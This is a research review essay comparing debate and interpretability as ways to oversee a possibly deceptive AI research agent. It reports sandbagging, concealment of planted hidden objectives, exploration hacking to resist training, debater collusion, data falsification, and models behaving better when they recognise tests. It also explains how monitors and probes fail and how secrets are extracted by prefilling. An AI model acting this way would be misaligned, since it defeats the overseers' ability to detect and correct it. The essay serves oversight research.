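The judge wins 51.7% of debates, barely more than the half it would win by tossing a coin. That is far above the win rates in the other three games, but random play almost never wins those. Oversight therefore seems to largely fail in all four games at this gap, and the estimated win rates fall further as the gap widens.

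These extrapolations are rough. The models played deceptive roles because they were prompted to, the leaderboard is an imperfect measure of ability, and the debates concerned questions from existing datasets. On one of those datasets, ability made little difference to either judges or debaters. The slopes also come from models that had no training in debate, so they can't be used to predict the outcome of a training run like Google DeepMind's. But they make it hard to argue that a procedure that works with a slightly weaker judge will work with a much weaker one.

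### From exam questions to research reports

The clearest successes of debate so far involve programs, puzzles and mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong and software can usually check it. There is no answer key for the earlier example of an agent reporting that its training method removes dangerous knowledge. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues claim that their results extend to this kind of work. A persuasive critic has more room to quibble when nobody can say exactly how much evidence is enough.

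Testing debate on mathematics may make it look worse than it is in one respect, because Google DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. If Bob shows that Alice skipped a step, her answer may still be right, and the judge has to work out the problem itself to be sure. With a research report, a single flaw can be enough to reject the result. If Bob shows that the analysis script loaded the wrong file, the supervisors can reject the result without knowing the correct one.

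The debates were also far shorter than the games in the theory. Most successful debates had a solution and one critique, which is enough only when the critic can point straight to the error and the judge can recognise it.

Finally, nearly all of the questions were about the world, such as whether a program works or what happened in a story. The supervisors also want to know about the agent. For instance, when it reports a correct score, they want to know whether it took the score from the logs or just wrote down the number they expected. If Bob accused Alice of writing down the expected number and she denied it, a judge who sees only text would have to take one debater's word for it.

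## Do a model's internals reveal what its behaviour hides?

If someone can interpret Alice's activations, they might show whether she took her score from the logs or wrote down the number her supervisors expected. Auditing games test how well current tools do this. A red team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and a blue team searches for it.

A blue team that finds the behaviour with interpretability tools might have done just as well by talking to the model. The most informative games therefore test whether interpretability helped, either by comparing investigators with different access or by giving the same investigator different tools.

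### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the game that much later work builds on. They gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models (the models that score outputs during training) by exploiting their flaws. They first trained it on invented documents describing such flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal its objective when asked about it.

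Three of the four blue teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. The successful teams' advantage may have come from the data rather than the model's internals, since anyone who searched the data for the right words could find documents about the flaws without reading any activations. The fourth team's failure may also have been partly bad luck, since it was the only team with restricted access.

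People can't play the same game twice, because they remember the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with AI agents that start fresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

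Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. In one published example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that its target model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. However, Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so they may do worse on a new one.

### Secrets that come out under questioning

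Access to training data complicates the comparison, and later researchers removed that access. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model trained to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another receives an ordinary request with a coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, and follows the instruction without revealing it. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret.

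The best methods were black-box, meaning that they used the model's text and not its internals. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. The model has learned to refuse, but a refusal is unlikely once the reply begins to reveal the secret. In *user sampling*, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. This can work because models are usually trained to keep the secret only in the assistant's replies. With these methods, the auditor guessed correctly more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and for the user's gender. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow either method.

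The white-box methods included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer and lists the words it produces. A sparse autoencoder can return hundreds of active features, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \times \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average strength in the selected part of the text, and $d_f$ is the share of a large body of text on which it is active. Suppose a feature for women's health has strength 2 and is active on one word in a thousand, while a feature for punctuation has strength 4 and is active on half of all words. Their scores are 13.8 and 2.8, so the auditor first sees the women's health feature, which is more informative.

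Both tools helped the auditor do better than it did with the conversation alone. In most cases they didn't help when the researchers applied them to the original model, which had not yet learned the secret, so the useful signal came from the model's knowledge of the secret. But they helped less than prefilling did. A model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using it, and then its activations may not contain it. Almost no method recovered the secret word under direct questioning, although prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

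### When a model pretends to be weak

The research agent's deletion method raises a harder problem. If the model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge falls to chance, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may have learned to withhold it. Deliberately hiding an ability is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that shallow methods of removing dangerous knowledge could accidentally cause sandbagging.

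Their game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, involved five models. Three were benign, and two performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. The red team trained the two sandbaggers to imitate a real but weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, one of them correctly answered 11 with the password. Without it, the model listed the instruments, overlooked that there were five trombones and answered 8.

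The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It then had 80 more hours, when it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
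| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It ended the first phase confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Reading transcripts and varying prompts had failed because the imitation left little for an investigator to notice.

Probes did better. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, which is one of the clearest cases of activations containing a signal that the answers didn't. But the probes also raised false alarms on benign models. The red team had trained some of its models, including a benign one, to overuse double negatives because it had seen deception probes react to them. The blue team had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones and largely ignored the probes. Its predictions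 would have been somewhat better if it had relied on them more.

Training was the most effective approach. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers showed their full ability on that test. A model that lacks an ability should gain much less from one example. But some benign models improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The blue team also ran out of time to try it on the task where Oak was sandbagging.

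This kind of training requires access to the weights but not an understanding of them. The research agent's supervisors could train the edited model on one correct answer and see whether the score recovers. If it jumps from chance to its old level, the edit probably hid the knowledge instead of deleting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that training may recover abilities more easily from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags for its own reasons. They also had only one blue team and a handful of models, so they couldn't estimate how often any of these methods works.

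### Fifty-six models, one investigator

*AuditBench*, a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme, allows a more systematic comparison. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts.

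They planted each behaviour by training models either on documents describing it or on example conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training only showed the models examples of good concealment, while the stronger version also penalised confessions. Together, these methods gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts per model with each tool to identify the behaviour. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if at least one was right.

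| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but their techniques added nothing when the investigator used them without help. They helped only when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The white-box tools (the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle) read activations from 50 generic prompts. Some of the black-box advantage may therefore come from the variety of prompts, and a white-box tool might do better with the same variety.

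The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Here are the average changes in success compared with ordinary chat:

| How the behaviour was planted | Milder concealment training | Stronger concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

Black-box tools had a similar weakness. On models trained on documents, the best of them, raw text continuation, succeeded 86.6% of the time with milder concealment and 82.6% with stronger concealment, perhaps because it has the same format as their training data. On the hardest quarter of the models, those trained with example conversations and stronger concealment, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. *AuditBench* therefore shows an advantage for prompting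 only on the easier targets.

Interpretability looks better in some individual cases. With one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in only 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat. It succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, because it got ideas for questions from features for regulation and criticism of government, and 14 times with an activation oracle. But it succeeded 15 times by prefilling with a helper, so the information was also available without access to the model's internals. No white-box tool helped it find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. User sampling did help, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there.

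### From a clue to the right guess

A tool can return the right evidence and still not help the person or model using it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for cheating.

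Extra tools can also mislead an investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they did not engage in. The investigator noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and spent its time on false leads, which helps explain why honesty steering had the worst result in the table.

A more capable investigator or a human expert might make better use of the same clues. The teams in the game by Marks and colleagues were researchers who could recognise an interesting feature and decide what to do next. But investigators can misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and investigators mistook this for flattery. So a low success rate in *AuditBench* doesn't show that a tool's output lacked the answer, but it matters for companies that hope to automate their audits, because they need the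 whole process to work.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes avoid some of this difficulty because they return a single score for a question chosen in advance. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained a probe on simple facts that a model had stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest. In tests on more realistic cases of deception, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses.

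Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is a problem when deception is rare. Suppose the research agent writes 10,000 reports and ten of them are deceptive. The probe would catch nine or ten of these, but it would also flag about 100 honest reports, so fewer than one in ten flagged reports would be deceptive. Closely checking the 110 or so flagged reports would still be far better for the supervisors than checking the same number at random.

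The actual false-alarm rate may be much higher, because the 1% applies only to text similar to the chat data used to set the threshold. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that, in later tests, such probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. The probes may have learned to separate factual from creative writing, which would have been enough to do well on many examples. The double negatives in the sandbagging game caused the same kind of error. A probe on the research agent might similarly flag a passage that explores a hypothesis the agent doesn't believe.

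Google DeepMind was disappointed with sparse autoencoders partly because of a 2025 comparison with simple probes for recognising harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features worked on familiar kinds but did clearly worse on new ones.

Later findings are mostly similar. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which examines how agents decide to use tools, also treats a probe on raw activations as the better predictor. It uses sparse autoencoder features as well because people can inspect them. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little overall benefit on any type of model, despite the success with AI regulation.

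These comparisons are somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already suspect deception or sandbagging and know how to produce it. A sparse autoencoder can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, as one did with AI regulation. But if supervisors already know what they want to detect, the evidence favours the probe.

### Planted and natural behaviour

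All of these games assume that finding a planted behaviour is much like finding one that arises by itself. Cywiński and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. In an early version of their study, they trained the models for two settings on the secret alone. The models' activations were biased towards the secret even when it was irrelevant, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well. When they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data, the tools' advantage shrank.

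Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this effect directly by planting three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They tried to read the quirk from the activations with an activation oracle, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

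The training method made a large difference to how easily the tools could read a model. The difference should have been small if the tools measured only whether the model had the quirk. No method consistently produced the easiest models to read across quirks, tools and base models. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding a separate round at the end, often produced models that were among the hardest to read. Models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders but found so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

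These models have only about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the effects may differ in size in commercial models. But the study casts doubt on any auditing result based on a single way of planting a behaviour. For example, the 42% success rate of Anthropic's agents comes from one model with one objective.

The training method also affects black-box audits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model described its planted bias and how often a black-box audit uncovered it. An auditing game whose models often describe their biases will therefore make questioning look effective. Questioning could work much less well on a model that had learned a harmful habit without ever describing it.

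Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided planting anything. They collected strange responses that ordinary models gave to realistic prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code that contained this function:

`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min`

In 26 of 30 responses, the model wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

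Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original exchange and predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. They compared predictions from the text alone with predictions that also used an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

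None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as a memorised association, but at other times they missed the cause or misled the predictor.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted secret often appears in the activations as an out-of-place concept. If "gold" is active when nobody has mentioned gold, an auditor knows what to investigate. In the code example, the words "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations adds no information. The predictor needs evidence of whether they caused the mistake. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly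 included such a causal link only 0.6% of the time.

The test let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them would come too close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This excluded the kind of evidence that made the Texas and Sacramento example convincing. The causes were also in the prompt, where a capable reader could find them, while a hidden aim might not appear in the text at all. The result is therefore strong evidence against using these tools to explain everyday behaviour, but weaker evidence against using them to search for hidden aims. Still, a tool that can't explain a misread function is hard to trust on a question whose answer nobody can check.

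### Audits of released models

Companies often release a model with a system card, a report on the tests they ran. For the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards, Anthropic used automated auditing agents to look for behaviour such as scheming and self-preservation. Much of this work is black-box, meaning that it doesn't examine the model's internals. For Claude 4, one agent held hundreds of conversations with the model in parallel and uncovered behaviours described in the system card, including a tendency to drift into spiritual language. In a separate test, the same agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

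The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of a model's internals changing a conclusion. Misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, which made the clean test results much weaker evidence of good character, because some of the good behaviour seemed to depend on the model knowing about the test. Anthropic released the model anyway, so the experiment had more effect on how far the test could be trusted than on what the company did.

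Questioning could have supplied part of this, since Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it recognised a test. But those statements don't show whether the recognition affected its behaviour. To find that out without using the model's internals, the testers would have had to write scenarios that the model took to be real, and they couldn't be sure they had removed every clue. Steering let them change the model's recognition directly while keeping the scenario the same.

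Other uses of interpretability in system cards have led to weaker conclusions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, use it to look for things the models didn't say, such as suspicions of being tested, thoughts about whoever was grading them, and negative emotions. No independent method can confirm such findings, and Anthropic hedges most of them. They can give researchers a reason to run more tests, but they are too uncertain to settle whether a model is safe to release.

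Anthropic has also tested its audit process as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an auditing agent three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. However, they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't conflict with the blue team's failure to catch Cedar.

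### What questioning could not obtain

Researchers often defend interpretability tools as a source of hypotheses. A tool that is wrong half the time can still be useful if it suggests something nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had helped explain a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered English questions in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another, a model ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer itself.

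Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour, which weakens the claim that the tools found something unexpected. But one of the causes was that models plan their rhymes ahead, and Opus may have known this already because researchers published it in 2025. A correct guess is also hard to tell apart from wrong guesses that sound equally plausible. If the activations had helped researchers choose among these guesses, they would have been useful even though Opus could list the right one.

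The sandbagging probes and the steering of Sonnet 4.5 are the best evidence that internals can add to what behaviour shows. In the sandbagging game, extensive reading and prompting failed to expose Cedar, but the activations of a sandbagging model contained a signal. With Sonnet 4.5, steering let the testers examine whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, which they could otherwise have done only by making their scenarios more convincing. However, the blue team couldn't tell its true alarms from false ones, and steering may have changed more than the model's recognition of the test.

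Examining a model's internals has revealed information that skilled questioning missed, but only in a few cases, and it hasn't yet given auditors a dependable advantage. When researchers have tried both methods on the same planted secrets, good prompting has usually worked better. In the largest comparison, though, neither method helped much with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger concealment training.

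Alice's supervisors could check her score without reading her activations. They could change the number in the logs, have her write the report again, and see whether the score in the report changes too. Her activations would be more useful if the supervisors couldn't run this experiment, or if she might notice that the logs had been altered. But in those cases it is also hardest for the supervisors to check that they have read the activations correctly.

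## What each method assumes about a model that may deceive

The hardest case for the supervisors is when Alice misleads them on purpose. Suppose she wants future models to keep their dangerous knowledge, an aim nobody intended her to have. She discovers that the deletion method only hides this knowledge. The edited model fails the original test questions but answers many of them when they are reworded. She tests only the original wording and truthfully reports that the score falls to chance.

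The supervisors can use either method without trusting Alice. However, debate works only if both debaters try to win, and interpretability works only if her deception shows up in the activations that the tools examine, in a form the tools can detect.

### Debaters who try to win

A model with a bad aim can still be a useful critic. If Bob points out that Alice never reworded the questions, he wins the debate and the reward. Over many debates, training should make him better at finding such flaws and make Alice less willing to risk them. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael responds similarly to the worry that rewarding debaters for winning will teach them to lie or manipulate. He thinks the judge has to rely on the other debater to point out when a debater does this.

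This protection fails if Bob notices the flaw but doesn't mention it. He might instead complain that Alice ran the experiment too few times, and she might respond by running it five more times. The judge would then decide for Alice, which is the right verdict given the arguments it heard.

Bob might keep quiet to influence his own training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during training to affect the outcome. This can work because reward strengthens only behaviour that the model produces. If Bob would mention rewording in one debate in a million, there is about a 90% chance that he never mentions it in 100,000 training debates and so is never rewarded for it.

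In one common training method, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces each attempt according to how its reward compares with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the rewards. If Bob makes the same harmless complaint every time and always gets the same reward, every attempt is average, so there is nothing for training to reinforce.

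The definition of exploration hacking also requires a hidden ability, so a debater who can't find the flaw doesn't meet it. A hidden ability might appear when someone rephrases the prompt or slightly changes the weights. Sometimes the reward stays flat and training seems to have failed, but a model can also earn a high reward while avoiding the particular behaviour its developers wanted. For example, Bob could keep a high win rate by arguing as well as he can on every other subject and holding back only when a debate is about deleting knowledge.

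To test whether a model could resist training like this, Jang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to write subtly faulty code whenever a task loaded Inspect, a software package that the UK AI Security Institute developed for safety evaluations. The model passed about 65% of the tests on ordinary tasks and about 20% when Inspect was present. The researchers then rewarded it for correct code. A version that had received only a little training to write faulty code recovered much of its ability, but a more thoroughly trained version did not improve on the tasks with Inspect.

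The model's strategy also affected how much training improved its accuracy. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that tried to answer wrongly went from 25% correct to over 50% once the researchers rewarded correct answers. A model that picked the shortest answer didn't improve at all, although it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the other model. A habit of avoiding one topic in debates might be similarly hard to train away.

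These models resisted because the researchers had trained them to. They were easy to catch because they wrote openly in their private reasoning about underperforming, and another model could usually identify them from their answers alone. About 100 steps of training on good solutions from a smaller model restored their coding ability. Bob's supervisors would find it harder to do the same, because they would need examples of the objections he was withholding. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, though they were less inclined to act on such a strategy than they were able to think of one.

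### When the debaters want the same thing

Bob might also keep quiet because he shares Alice's aim. The zero-sum rules are supposed to prevent such collusion, but they give Bob a reason to expose her only if he cares more about the reward than about that aim. Two copies of the same model may not need to exchange messages to collude, because both can avoid the subject of rewording if each expects the other to do so.

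People can't judge every training debate, so the company would train a model to imitate their verdicts. Buhl and colleagues warn that this simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They propose testing whether the judge is capable of such scheming, but leave open whether an argument based on such tests would hold for a sufficiently capable judge.

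Collusion between debaters is hard to sustain during training. If one debater raises the winning objection even once, it wins, and training makes it more likely to raise the objection again. The debaters can keep colluding only if they almost never try that objection, in which case they are also exploration hacking. If the company stops training after deployment, raising the objection once no longer makes the debater more likely to repeat it.

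A better judge would solve neither problem. Even a judge who never made a mistake about the arguments in front of it would read a debate about repetitions and rule correctly on repetitions. To penalise Bob for his silence, it would have to think of rewording the questions itself, and a judge who could do that reliably would hardly need debaters. High accuracy in experiments with cooperative critics is therefore little evidence of what would happen with critics who have a reason to hold back.

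### The reply in the safety case

The safety case sketch allows that the agent may be scheming. In a forum version, UK AISI argues that debate, with good human judgement and enough exploration, would reward the right behaviour. Continued training would then keep the agent's behaviour close to what the reward favours, which is enough in settings where a few mistakes do little harm.

The first step requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up a high reward from strategies it hasn't tried. The advantage over looking for scheming directly is that developers don't have to define scheming or find it in the network. They only have to find out whether the debaters could have earned much more reward.

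Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether the debaters are playing as well as they can. The company could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly fell, this would be some evidence that she had already been playing her best. The company could also sample many arguments from a model it trusts and keep the best ones, to estimate how much better the debaters should be able to do. Other ideas use interpretability to predict whether the debaters stopped improving because they had reached their best play or because they had failed to explore. Each method has a gap. For instance, further training won't help if Bob keeps withholding the same objection, and a trusted model may be too weak to think of it.

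A flawed reward limits the value of even a perfect exploration guarantee, because debaters who explore freely are likely to find a judge's weakness, as Google DeepMind's Bob did with long critiques. The safety case therefore needs both a good judge and a guarantee that the debaters are trying.

The second step addresses the possibility that Alice plays well in training and changes her behaviour afterwards. Debate would continue to evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and the company would update the model at regular intervals. Buhl and colleagues give a formula for how much worse such an agent could do than a fully aligned one over $T$ decisions:

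$$O\!\left(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\right)$$

The $O$ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. Here $\rho$ is the largest possible loss from one decision, $k$ is the delay before the next update, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first term covers losses while the agent adapts to new conditions. It doubles when the number of decisions quadruples, so the average loss per decision falls. The second term covers the remaining errors and grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

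Both terms are multiplied by $\rho$, so Buhl and colleagues confine the argument to settings where no single error is catastrophic. They try to keep $\rho$ small by isolating the data centre, resetting it after each task and excluding questions that depend on value judgements. They also assume the agent is only slightly superhuman. Continued training could undermine this assumption by making the agent more capable and bringing more harmful actions within its reach.

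The exploration guarantee doesn't exist yet. Buhl and colleagues write that they don't know how to get one and call this a major gap. Debate training exists, but the experiment by Kenton and colleagues used short debates on mathematics problems with known answers. Continued training relies on familiar methods, though the sketch doesn't define what counts as a single action for an agent that works alone for twelve hours.

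A company could build the isolated data centre today, but it would have to show that the isolation works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's most capable released model, describes how OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

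### A thought where the tools look

Interpretability doesn't depend on how hard the debaters try to win. The supervisors can record Alice's activations while she works. If she is thinking about how to keep them from rewording the questions, they may be able to read that thought even though neither she nor Bob mentions it.

But researchers have to apply the tools in the right place. A lie detector would catch a great deal of deception without anyone having to understand Alice's aims, but only where she believes one thing and writes another. It should find nothing here, because her sentence about the score is true. She deceived her supervisors hours earlier, when she decided which questions to use. Even that decision might not involve an explicit thought about deception if training had turned it into a habit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its lines to a fixed width without any numbers appearing in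 the Jacobian lens, and a habit of choosing convenient tests could be just as hard to see.

A probe also works only as long as the direction it has learned still represents the same thing. In the study of planted quirks by Szablewski and colleagues, the training method strongly affected how easily the tools could read the same quirk. Continued training might therefore change the representations that a probe was built to read. A company that wanted to use both methods would presumably have to retest its probes after each update.

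### Nanda's doubts about reliability

In 2025, Nanda argued that interpretability does not offer a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. Interpretability is appealing for this purpose because a deceptive model can write whatever its supervisors want to read, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. Nanda once thought it could provide such safeguards, but came to think that it also falls short of the standard used to judge behavioural tests.

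His first reason is that the tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, and researchers can miss features or misread the ones they find. Most of the best results came from toy models or older language models. Applying the methods to larger models will probably require a lot of work by other AI models, which can also make mistakes. Researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against, so they rely on indirect measures of varying quality.

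The hardest problem is showing that deception is absent. Researchers could prove that a model has a deceptive mechanism by finding one, but if they find none, they might have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. Networks seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure.

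One possible answer is to run only the part of the model that people understand. If researchers could explain 99.9% of Alice's computation, they could remove the other 0.1%, along with any deception in it, and use the rest. This would be a good solution, but current explanations fall far short of 99.9%. It also depends on what counts as understanding. A feature may have a sensible label while its exact strength carries information that the label doesn't cover, so the part researchers think they understand could still contain something harmful.

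Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doesn't think behavioural methods will reach that standard either. He is less confident in his forecast if AI systems start doing interpretability research in large numbers. His argument is strongest against treating a scan that finds no problems as proof of safety, and none of the 2026 results overcomes that objection. It is much weaker against using interpretability tools to find problems.

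That is why he wants the work to continue. A tool can help even if it is less accurate than behavioural tests, provided that it doesn't always fail in the same cases:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{tests miss}) \times P(\text{probe misses} \mid \text{tests miss})$$

Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive agents and a probe misses half. If their failures are independent, only 10% of deceptive agents get past both. If the probe misses every agent that the tests miss, the figure stays at 20%. Activations and behaviour come from the same model, so the failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Nanda's argument requires only some independence, which is much easier to achieve than high reliability.

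### Written reasoning

The reasoning that many models write before they answer is a third source of evidence, between debate and interpretability. Anyone can read it, as with a debate, but Alice would write it while working, not to persuade a judge. Supervisors can learn from it if she needs to write down her thinking and doesn't leave out what would expose her. Both conditions became less likely to hold with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra wrote shorter reasoning, left it empty or nearly empty more often, and could do more without writing any. It was also better at controlling its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning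 needed for a hard task inside unrelated text, so a long research project might still leave readable evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that the findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, but concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond their written reasoning. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' fear that other companies will extend Astra's design until people can't read their models' reasoning at all.

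### An agent that passes every test

Suppose Alice now passes 1,000 tests without a single failure. If the tests are a random sample of her future work, the supervisors can calculate the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

They can be 95% confident that she will fail in less than about 0.3% of future reports. But the calculation assumes that she behaves the same way in tests and in real work. If she recognises tests and behaves well only then, 1,000 successes are almost no evidence of how she behaves the rest of the time.

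Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, doesn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo discounts these low rates partly because Astra often wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Across Apollo's tests, it did so in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI later added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

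Debate can check each answer when it matters. The supervisors don't have to predict how Alice will behave next month if they can hold a debate on next month's report before they use it. If they know the judge's error rate and the debaters try to win, they could certify her reports one at a time. Each certificate would cover only the question they asked. A debate about whether the score falls to chance should end with a correct "yes", but the supervisors want to know whether the knowledge is gone. Michael argues more broadly that truthful answers wouldn't settle alignment, because what people ask for can differ from what they want.

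Checking answers one at a time also leaves the company vulnerable to a rare deception with serious consequences. Alice might behave well in 9,999 reports and deceive her supervisors in the one that decides whether the company adopts the deletion method. The company can still debate that report, but if Bob shares her aim, he has the most reason to keep quiet about that one. Training on the result afterwards would be too late if the damage couldn't be undone.

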